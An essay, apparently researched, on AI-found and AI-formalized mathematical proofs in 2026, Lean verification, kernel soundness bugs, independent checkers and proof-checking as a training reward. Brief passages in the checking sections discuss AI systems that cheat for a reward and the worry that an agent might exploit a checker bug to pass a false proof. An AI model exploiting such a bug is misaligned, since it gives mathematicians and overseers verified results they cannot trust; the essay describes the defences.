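The Jacobian conjecture, then 87 years old, was that a polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map whenever its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. This determinant measures how the map stretches areas. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes it. Over the summer, Alpöge reported that Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample, according to TechSpot. A counterexample is easy to check, because a computer algebra program can compute the determinant, and two different points that the map sends to the same place show that nothing can undo it.

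The invariant subspace problem required more theory. The question was whether every bounded operator on a separable Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional space, has an invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. An operator is a rule that transforms the vectors of a space linearly, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. In a complex space of finite dimension two or more, every operator has such a subspace because it multiplies some nonzero vector by a number. In infinite dimensions there may be no such vector. The shift, which sends (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) to (0, x₁, x₂, …), has none, but the sequences that begin with zero still form an invariant subspace.

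On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, presenting an operator that has none. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that an internal model found the argument, that the company's researchers confirmed it and that a formal version passed the proof checkers.

Each of the two Navier–Stokes results also constructs a single pathological object. Such problems may suit AI particularly well, because a model can propose many candidates and discard the ones that fail. The successes also include the Riemann hypothesis, which is a statement about infinitely many zeros and could not have been proved by a single example.

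### Fermat's Last Theorem, from a known proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and a community project led by Kevin Buzzard had been formalizing the theorem since 2024. The plan for the first phase alone is 86 pages long, and people expected the work to take years.

Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic whose group at Columbia University builds tools for formalization, wanted to see how far Claude would get. Anthropic says the run began on 7 August. Claude had a complete formal proof eleven days later. The proof followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument, so the overall strategy came from people. Claude had to fill in what a specialist reader takes for granted, as well as the large parts of number theory missing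 from Mathlib, which together came to about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of what they had already done and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic credits the later success to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group had built, which changed the work in three ways:

- It stored the statements of all theorems in a graph that showed which ones depended on which. An agent could look up what still needed a proof instead of relying on its own memory of the project.
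- It kept statements and proofs in separate files. Code that uses a theorem needs only its statement, so Lean didn't have to process the proof again each time.
- It attached a description in ordinary language to every statement, which let agents find and reuse earlier results.

The only mathematical input from people during the run was brief instructions, such as one to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. Anthropic describes the work as largely autonomous, which seems fair for those eleven days. But this description omits that people noticed why the first attempts were failing and moved the agents to a better system, a decision that probably mattered more than any of the instructions.

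The run used about six billion output tokens, or about 460 per line of the finished 13-million-line proof. Writing a line of code takes far fewer tokens, so most of the output presumably went into reasoning, planning and discarded attempts. Without automatically generated boilerplate, the proof has about 10.5 million lines, roughly 7% of which came from the failed early efforts.

Formalizing smaller theorems no longer requires a budget like that. Researchers at Anthropic needed three days and three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

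### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built, a little like primes among whole numbers. Under the classification theorem, each finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Around a hundred mathematicians contributed to the original proof over several decades, in papers totaling thousands of pages.

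Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced a formal version by 12 November. Like the Fermat proof, it is evidence about formalizing, but the statement was much harder to write down than Fermat's. It has to define every family and all 26 exceptions, and Mathlib still lacks most of the exceptions. Xena counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, and the file with the statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of that library. Axiom's system therefore decided more of what the theorem says than Claude did for Fermat, where Mathlib already had the statement.

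### Missing failures

None of these cases gives a success rate. A company that announces ten solved problems may have tried twelve or ten thousand. Failed attempts usually stay private, and the August run on the Riemann hypothesis probably became public only because it produced something else of value.

A few of the records include the number of problems tried. The study of 700 Erdős problems found five new solutions, a rate of 0.7%. OpenAI's October collection contained about 370 families of results from about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the problems and models were different and a family of results isn't the same unit as a solved problem. OpenAI also chose its own questions and decided which answers to publish.

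Selection can also make the successes look more typical than they are. If AI labs try every famous problem and announce only the ones they solve, the list will consist of problems that happened to suit their models. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that this doubt was reasonable until November but that people had chosen the Riemann hypothesis as a test long in advance. That is a good reply to the charge of picking problems after the fact. It shows that AI can solve at least one extremely hard problem, but not how often AI would solve others.

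The Millennium Prize Problems are a slightly larger test of the same kind. The Clay Mathematics Institute fixed the list of seven problems in 2000, so nobody could have chosen them to suit language models. People had solved one by the start of 2026, and AI-assisted work settled two of the remaining six within three months. But six problems are a very small sample, and the labs haven't said how much effort they have spent on the other four.

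The human record has the same gap. People submitted 621 wrong proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem in the first year after a German prize for it was announced in 1908, and professional mathematicians never publish most of their failed attempts.

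## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians accept it because software checked it, so it matters what exactly the software checked. Kevin Buzzard took this up in November 2026 on his blog, Xena. Some people assume that a paper with Lean code attached must be correct. Others point to recent bugs in Lean, and to AI systems that cheat for a reward, and conclude that a Lean check is worth very little. Buzzard thinks the truth is more subtle, and that a Lean proof is good evidence once somebody has answered four questions:

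1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or did it get past a bug in the checker?

For many papers in OpenAI's October collection, nobody had yet run the tests needed to answer all four questions, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

### Getting the statement right

Buzzard's example for the first question is the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails because Lean counts zero as a natural number, slightly adapted here:

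```lean
import Mathlib

def FermatAttempt : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The repair is to require that a, b and c are positive:

```lean
def FermatRepaired : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c →
    3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The original mistake would be found quickly, since no prover can prove a false statement with a sound checker. Mistakes that leave a statement true but change its meaning are more dangerous. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example. A text defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so r is undefined. But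 a function in Lean must return a value for every input, and Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The Lean version therefore has n = 0 and r = 1, and the proof passes the checker.

How much someone must read to check that a formal statement is right depends on the theorem. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on thousands of lines of AI-written definitions outside Mathlib, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions for the sporadic groups. He thinks that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

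That evidence is stronger against some errors than others. If one definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a group that exists, and the theorem would then be false and have no proof. But if the definition of a family were too broad, the theorem would be weaker but still true, and Axiom's system could have proved it without anyone noticing the mistake.

Sometimes the main statement is missing, as with some of OpenAI's October results. Meta had a worse problem in spring 2026, when it announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean and produced 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote the reactions of Lean users. Meta reported that it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry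 results Meta had proved were the ones Mathlib already contained. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by asking other AI models.

One safeguard against proving the wrong theorem is to get the statement from someone other than the prover. The Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, has an early example involving one of Erdős's problems. ChatGPT wrote nearly all of a formal proof thousands of lines long. The human co-authors noted that there was little danger of this mistake because Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection already had the statement. This safeguard is good but imperfect, because independently written statements can also be wrong, like the ones h1 exposed.

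A formal statement can also match the official wording of a problem without capturing what people wanted to know. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) describes such a case. The problem's official wording allows an outside force, but most specialists were thinking of the version without one. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that "the Clay Problem is settled" but that the main problem was not. Within two weeks, three mathematicians had proved that OpenAI's method could never work without a contrived force. Even a perfect Lean check of OpenAI's theorem would not have addressed Silvestre's objection.

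### Compiling the code and comparing statements

Answering the second question was not trivial for Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof. He put the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In principle anyone can check a Lean proof, but checking the largest ones requires access to a machine like that.

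Compiling also doesn't settle what the code has proved. In a project with thousands of files, the final theorem might use a familiar name for an unfamiliar definition, or depend on an extra axiom. A tool called comparator checks for both problems. The person checking writes a short challenge file that contains the intended statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator builds the submitted code in a sandbox and checks that it proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones. The person then has to read only the challenge file and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is.

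Compiling Lean code means running programs, so a malicious submission could alter the challenge file. Anyone who has already compiled the submission outside the sandbox can no longer be sure that comparator is checking the right statement. Comparator can also run automatically, and lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* uses it this way to check every solution before listing it.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

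The fourth question is about soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. In principle, one such bug is enough to undermine every proof the checker accepts, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

Lean's kernel had some of these bugs before 2026. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that the developers rewrote most of Lean for version 4 but kept the old kernel and extended it, partly to make it faster. The additions, which included arithmetic with very large numbers and support for more complicated kinds of definitions, introduced some soundness bugs. Mario Carneiro found and fixed another while building a verified checker called lean4lean.

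According to Breitner, who works on Lean, people found very few such bugs for years. Then AI models became very good at finding them, and a short spike of discoveries followed in 2026 in the Lean kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. De Moura published two postmortems in August alone.

Finding a bug in the kernel doesn't make earlier proofs wrong. A proof written in good faith would be affected only if it hit the bug by accident, and rechecking it with the repaired kernel would expose the problem. People worried more about deliberate exploits, since an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove a hard theorem. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this unless somebody told it to, and he dismisses the apparent cases as publicity stunts. Still, models learn to exploit the rewards they train on, so it makes sense to fix these bugs before an agent uses one.

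The quickest response was to add checkers. Lean can export a finished proof to a file, and a separately written program can check it again. A false proof would then have to get past every program. The Lean Kernel Arena, which had 36 checkers in December, tests them on valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by speed.

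Several checkers are better than one, but the 36 checkers are not fully independent. They all implement the same logic, and lean4lean follows the official kernel's code very closely. If the logic itself were flawed, every checker that implemented it correctly would have the same flaw.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

Breitner wanted a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. He didn't have the theory for that at first, so in July he asked Claude to build a more modest checker that justified each of its steps in set theory. When it simplified an expression e to e′, for example, it also had to prove that the two stood for the same set. It worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

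Con-leche, its successor, avoids this overhead because its proof covers the checking program once and for all. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, set theory contains a model in which they all hold. No model makes 0 = 1 true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Although con-leche offers more certainty than the official kernel, it checks Mathlib with 31% fewer instructions.

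The proof covers con-leche's code, but computers run a compiled version of it, and Lean's compiler or the software that supports running programs could have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Rust has its own compiler, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug, so a proof that passes both con-leche and con-ron is well protected against such bugs.

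The proof about con-leche still rests on two assumptions. The first is that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The second is that the official Lean kernel checked the proof correctly, so trust in the new kernel depends partly on the old one. A bug in the old kernel could in theory have let through a faulty proof. This would do harm only if the faulty proof also hid a real error in con-leche, which is possible but takes two separate failures.

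### Checking the Riemann proof in a day

All of this already existed when Alpöge released his proof on 20 November. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had answered Buzzard's four questions about it.

The statement took the least work. Specialists in Lean and in number theory had vetted Mathlib's version, and Alpöge's library depends directly only on Mathlib, so there was no intermediate library of definitions to read.

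Next, dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines and reproduced the export file. This ruled out one faulty or compromised machine having produced a file that didn't come from the published code. The export contains the raw proof and no programs, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect the later checks.

To find out what the library proved, the community wrote a small file that imports only Mathlib and states the Riemann hypothesis on its own. Two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem has exactly that statement.

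The export then went through several checkers, including the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and others that third parties had written in different programming languages. The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their certificate is for the ordinary Riemann hypothesis and doesn't mention the generalized version that Alpöge also proved.

A person who still doubts the result has to doubt set theory, the computers or the definitions. A computer fault would have had to cause the same error on many machines and in several unrelated programs. A wrong definition of the zeta function would almost certainly have broken some of Mathlib's many proofs of known facts about it, such as its value of π²/6 at s = 2. A newly written definition of a sporadic group usually has no such collection of theorems to test it. For most AI-written proofs, the definitions are now a more likely source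 of error than the kernel.

Size may become a problem again. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura warned in October that the current way of running external checkers doesn't scale to developments of this size. He wants more compact export files, and checkers that recheck only what has changed.

### The written proof beside the formal one

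The four questions are about whether a theorem is true. A paper also contains an argument in ordinary language. Bastounis and colleagues show why checking the theorem in Lean doesn't mean that Lean has also checked this argument.

In the simplest example, GPT-6 Astra was told to write up in Lean a proof that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the supplied proof used the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The model instead found the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. In another test, it received a correct proof about matrices and returned a different correct proof.

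We should expect both outcomes from a system that revises its code until Lean accepts it, without comparing its reasoning with the written proof. If that proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

The paper's main case is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of the written version solves an auxiliary equation and bounds the solution's derivatives up to order m. The written bound uses derivatives of the input up to order m + 4, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The two versions differ more in a later bound on a term involving pressure. The written bound depends on only one measure of how far apart two solutions are, while the Lean bound adds a second measure, based on their gradients, and is proved with different inequalities.

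The first mismatch looks harmless. Both arguments split the input into waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers, and add up the contributions. With m + 4 derivatives, the contribution of wave k shrinks at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)³, and with m + 5 it shrinks like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴. In two dimensions the total is finite as long as the exponent is above 2, so it is finite in both cases. The Lean bound is weaker than the written one but was evidently strong enough for the final theorem, since Lean accepted the whole proof.

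Bastounis and colleagues don't claim to have found an error in the written proof. *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift* (Reed, 2026) quotes Hansen as saying, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong," and reports that he added they were not calling it correct either. His co-author Fabian Circelli objected that formalization was being used to try to replace peer review. The article includes no reply from OpenAI.

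OpenAI's own wording allows both readings. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) offers "a writeup of the proof and a formalization in Lean", which suggests that the two contain the same argument. OpenAI describes the code as formalizing the paper's "results", which is true of the main theorem but, taken literally, not of Lemma 8.6. The criticism doesn't weaken the case that the theorem is true, but it does mean that anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper should check it first.

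The same paper makes the broader claim that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. The argument generalizes the example of the smallest n for which x + y = n has no solution, replacing x + y = n with an arbitrary polynomial equation. The definition makes sense only if the equation has no solution for some n, and no finite search can confirm that in general. No program can settle every case, which follows from the negative solution of Hilbert's tenth problem, a question about such equations.

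This is correct but matters less in practice than it seems to. It rules out a translator that gets every possible text right, but a translator could still ask for a proof that n exists and decline to translate if there is none. It would turn away some sound texts but never make this particular mistake. Human translators have no known way around the limit either.

Checking the match may not be so hard in practice. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two Navier–Stokes mismatches, it described each in a little over three minutes, although they had told it which passage to look at. Authors can also publish the comparison themselves. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. An accompanying guide lists the Lean declarations for every numbered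 statement and proof step, and notes where the two versions differ in form, such as where the code gives an explicit constant and the text gives only a rate of growth. The human author checked the main definitions and statements. No kernel can check the guide, but a referee who doubts one step can look up its code without reading the rest.

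## Conjectures, definitions and explanation

People have to judge whether a theorem was worth proving, whether its definitions will help with later theorems, and whether anybody understands it. These judgments take time, so there is much less evidence about AI's conjectures, definitions and explanations than about its proofs.

### Proposing conjectures

AI systems already make conjectures on a small scale. When LEAP splits a goal into lemmas, each lemma is a guess at something true and useful. Claude's suggestion of √X theta lifts for the Riemann proof was a much deeper guess of the same kind. Such guesses can be judged by whether they help prove the theorem, but a standalone conjecture has no such test. People posed all the famous problems that AI settled in 2026.

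Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, describe a system that tries to pose the next one. It works in three stages:

1. It searches for areas that seem ready for a major conjecture, such as those where a formula gives the main size of a quantity but nobody can pin down the error. The Riemann hypothesis fits this pattern.
2. It records scores for each draft on three criteria: how fundamental it is, how new it is, and how much a proof might reorganize the field.
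3. It writes the surviving drafts as Lean statements and runs three tests. Lean has to accept the statement, `exact?` must not find it in Mathlib, and `aesop`, a general-purpose tactic, must not prove it automatically.

All twenty candidates passed all three tests, but a false and uninteresting statement could pass them too. For example, Lean would accept the statement that every prime above a billion ends in 7, Mathlib doesn't contain it, and no tactic can prove it, because it is false (1,000,000,009 is prime). The case for calling the twenty candidates major therefore rests on their second-stage scores, and there is no accepted standard to compare those scores with.

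Wong and colleagues mention other systems that search for counterexamples or extremal shapes. Their task is easier because somebody has already asked the question and the search has a number to improve. Jiang and colleagues list generating conjectures and concepts as one of five priorities for future research.

### Why interestingness has no agreed measure

Difficulty and novelty are poor measures of how interesting a mathematical statement is. A random equation a page long may be extremely hard to solve and still interest no one, and the claim about primes ending in 7 is new but uninteresting. Counting how often later proofs use a result seems more promising, but it would rank facts like a + 0 = a near the top. A weighted combination of these measures might work better, but the choice of weights would depend on someone's taste.

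Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao*, an interview about the history of astronomy, also points out that the best evidence for a correct idea can take decades or even millennia to arrive, and that the better theory may make worse predictions in the meantime. Copernicus's theory of circular orbits around the sun made worse predictions, so anyone scoring theories by their accuracy at the time would have marked it down.

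A problem's value can depend on how it is solved. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that the problem had little direct practical importance, because engineers and forecasters already know what their fluid simulations can do. He had hoped that solving it would prepare the field for further advances, but he worried that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil the problem as a source of them. If he is right, a score based only on the problem's statement cannot capture its value.

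A chess program can learn which moves are good from who wins, but a system that proposes conjectures has no such result to learn from. Tristan Buckmaster's description of the events of September as "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", reported in *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), is therefore misleading for conjectures. Training such a system on another AI model's judgments is possible but risky. Wong and colleagues find that language models asked for a new conjecture tend to reword famous ones, extend existing theory in obvious ways or tell grand stories with no checkable claim. If the judging model rated any of these highly, training would produce more of them.

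### What a good definition does

Mathlib's definition of "even" is a small example of good design. It defines an even number as one of the form r + r, which makes sense for anything one can add, including polynomials and matrices. It defines a square the same way, with multiplication in place of addition, as r × r. A contributor who has proved that the product of two squares is a square can therefore have Lean translate the proof into one that the sum of two even numbers is even. Defining an even number as 2 × b is just as correct, but it makes this connection harder to see.

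Bad or duplicate definitions make theorems harder to reuse. If two projects define the same object differently, neither can use the other's theorems until somebody proves that the definitions are equivalent.

AI companies and enthusiasts had called for formalizing all of mathematics as quickly as possible. In October 2026, Jeremy Avigad, Kevin Buzzard, Johan Commelin and four other formalizers published a position that supports the goal but objects to the haste. They argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only if people can do something with it, such as generalize it, connect it to another field or find a better concept along the way. By this standard, they think Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has little lasting value, and Buzzard is continuing his own formalization of a more modern proof.

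They fear that mass-produced code would waste millions of dollars and could also discourage good research, disrupt the norms that research depends on and set the field back decades. "A lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all," they write. For example, a student or a funder who sees a theory announced as "done" could lose interest in a proper formalization.

So far this damage is a prediction. Their best example is the AI-generated sphere-packing code, which the original team threw away. It shows that such code can be useless, but the team carried on with its own version. They also praise some work by the AI companies, including OpenAI's on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the zeta function, because other mathematicians built on it.

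Their objection doesn't apply to every formalization. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor wrote *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* for mathematicians who just want to know whether their own paper is right. For this purpose, it doesn't matter if the code is ugly and nobody reuses it. A basic set of prompts is now enough to formalize a paper of under 150 pages if its proofs use only Mathlib and results proved in the paper.

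### The case for a fast library

Tau Ceti is an attempt to build a library quickly without repeating those mistakes. The Lean FRO (the nonprofit that develops Lean) and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating it. AI systems write and review all of the code, while humans write the roadmaps, which set out what to formalize and in what order, and the rubrics for the AI reviewers. Under these rubrics, reviewers must look for mistranslated definitions, vacuously true statements, and proofs that only move the difficulty elsewhere.

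The argument for speed is that research needs an enormous amount of standard material that nobody has formalized. Before doing research in Lean, a mathematician needs a formal version of everything a graduate student in the subject would know. Human contributors add this material slowly because they also curate it. Tau Ceti aims only for correct, reusable code, and its README calls curation, clarity and understanding "explicitly human activities" that belong in libraries such as Mathlib. Mathlib's contributors may take any code they want from Tau Ceti, but Tau Ceti doesn't submit code to Mathlib.

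The project also has rules to limit the harm that Avigad and colleagues describe. It follows Mathlib's design decisions, so it shouldn't produce a rival set of definitions. It will leave recent research topics to anyone who registers a credible plan to formalize them, and it will generally delete its own material to make room for a student's project. It won't wait for others to formalize basic material, on the grounds that a merely reusable version doesn't stop anyone from writing a better one.

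The two sides are closer than they look, since Avigad and colleagues also want a comprehensive library on an unprecedented scale. They differ mainly on whether AI-written definitions can be good enough to build on. Tau Ceti's developers concede that such definitions are untrustworthy at first and expect trust to come from proving many further theorems with them. The plan is reasonable but works only if people use the library. In late August, Reservoir's *TauCeti* page listed nine packages that depended on it, at least two of them versions of the same project. Axiom's classification of the finite simple groups has since used the library on a much larger scale.

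Meta also tried to work quickly, but with less care, and its library of translated textbooks is full of errors. *AutoformBot* (2026) describes how thousands of AI agents wrote the library's 500,000 lines.

### New theories or old ones?

Designing a library mostly means organizing existing concepts. The Riemann proof is a better place to look for new concepts. The final argument took up only 6.6% of the original Lean code, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). The rest of the code built the tools the argument needed, many of which were established theories that Mathlib had never included.

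In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used Claude to map five Lean proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the most fields (12) and had the highest share of links between steps that joined two different fields (29%). Zador is not a mathematician, and he sorted the steps automatically, largely by file name. The proof's size may also explain part of the result, since a proof that includes so many of its own tools will touch more fields. Still, the map is consistent with his report that the proof, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, needed no new kind of mathematics. Claude and Alpöge combined existing theories in a way nobody had thought of, which is a rare ability but different from inventing a theory.

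### Tao's ordering

On 20 November, Tao ranked the three big results announced that day from most to least "digested". The proof of breakdown for the Euler equations came first because it already had a version that people can read. The Navier–Stokes proof without a force came second. Its paper is technically readable and its strategy is clear, but it still needs a professional write-up. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only as Lean code.

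The three are ordered by how much work remains before other mathematicians can use the ideas, not by certainty, since all three have Lean versions. Tao had argued in a lecture that summer that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his description of the last stage, in which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

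### Explaining the Riemann proof

Work on digesting the proof began within hours. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides it into 14 components and sums up the argument in three steps. For the zeta function alone, they are roughly these:

1. Show that a certain weighted sum over the primes stays below x^θ, with θ as close to 1/2 as one likes, throughout some very long stretches of numbers. A stretch that starts at a million runs to a billion, and there are suitable stretches as far out as one likes.
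2. Show that a zero with real part above 1/2 would push the sum over this limit. A zero with real part 0.6 would make the sum vary on a scale of x^0.6. At x = 10^20 that is 10^12, while the limit is only a little above 10^10.
3. The zeros that matter lie symmetrically about the line with real part 1/2. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods. All the difficulty is in the first step, which requires the chains of theta lifts and a great deal of modern number theory.

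The written accounts so far explain only the easier part of the proof. By 22 November, Rubinstein had produced a 265-page guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a bound like the one in step 1, then reduces that bound to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved. Both rely on the Lean proof for the hardest part.

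The most useful step may have been the rewrite by Luke Sernau's team and Claude. Jay reports that volunteers had already tried to shrink the original by automatically deleting unused code, but they could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The rewrite removed more than 99%. Its longer edition includes documentation for human readers, whereas only one of the original's 175,000 files contained any comments. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming that the original corresponded to 250,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge has since admitted the 250,000 figure was a joke and that the real one is about 60,000. That lowers the estimate for the compact edition to about 300 pages, though compact code probably needs more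 explanation per line.

Nobody yet claims to understand the whole argument. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying in late November, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Torres notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, but Aaronson wrote that on the day of the release, before the rewrite greatly shortened the proof.

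### A lasting human advantage?

Many mathematicians have responded to the year's results by saying that proofs were never the purpose of mathematics. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) describes solving problems as a proxy for the real goal, human understanding, and says the proxy loses its value once machines can produce proofs without that understanding. He proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as the field has always done for proving an open problem. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, Alpöge and Claude have not yet proved the Riemann hypothesis.

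But the definition doesn't give people a lasting advantage. If an AI system writes a version that mathematicians find illuminating, it will meet De Toffoli and Duede's standard too. There are signs that this is coming. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a commentator whose colleague found one of OpenAI's October papers hard to read, asked Claude for a better version and got one. The commentator wonders why OpenAI hadn't done the same. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, had Claude Fable 5.2 build an interactive introduction to the hypothesis, with a chapter on the proof. Some of the bad writing of 2026 may be due to how little effort the companies put into it. That can't be the whole explanation, because First Proof's referees marked systems down for exposition when the systems had the information that they were writing for experts.

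Explanation will probably be easier to automate than choosing problems, because the feedback is faster. A specialist can tell in an afternoon whether a write-up helps, and a company can pay hundreds of specialists to do so. It may take thirty years to find out whether a definition will reorganize a field.

The delay may matter less than it seems, because mathematicians also learn their taste largely from the record of which old ideas proved useful, and language models are trained on more of that record than any person has read. One could test a model's taste by training it only on text written up to 1950, so that it can't have learned the answers from later work, and asking it which ideas in that year's papers would turn out to matter.

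## Proof checking as a training signal and answer check for other models

Szegedy expected a mathematical reasoner to become a component of other AI systems. Developers have tried four ways of connecting a prover, or just its checker, to another model:

| Connection | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | A model's answers to practice problems | A score that steers its training | Many answers get no verdict, and some verdicts are wrong |
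| Answer filter | Several candidate answers to one question | An answer with a proof, or none | The formal statement differs from the question |
| Prover as a tool | A precise claim from some larger task | A proof, a disproof or an error | The claim is too hard, or hard to state |
| Shared lemma store | Statements and proofs from many agents | Lemmas that any agent can cite | Nobody reviews most of the statements |

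Rewards and filters usually start from a question in ordinary language, so they depend on translation as much as on proof.

### Rewarding answers that have a proof

Models usually learn to reason by practising on problems with known answers, which are expensive to collect. A cheaper substitute is majority voting, in which the model answers each problem several times and training rewards the most common answer. When that answer is wrong, training makes the model more likely to repeat it.

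Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, use Lean to decide whether the majority deserves its reward:

1. The model answers a problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. A pipeline translates the problem and the candidate into a Lean statement and tries to prove it. It does this only once per problem, because checking every distinct answer would cost too much.
3. If Lean accepts a proof, the attempts that gave this answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
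4. If there is no proof, a fallback formula sets the rewards.

Suppose five attempts answer 12, two answer 10 and one answers 9. If 12 is proved, the five attempts that gave it each receive a reward of 1. If it is not, they each receive −0.002, the attempts that gave 10 each receive 0.11, and the one that gave 9 receives −0.20. The fallback therefore moves the model away from the unproved consensus and towards the second most common answer, which nobody has checked either.

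The team trained three small models on 7,500 competition problems. These are their average scores on nine benchmarks, which cover mathematics, code, following instructions and general knowledge:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Verdict of another language model | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
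| Proof check, zero if there is no proof | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof check with the fallback | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Known answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

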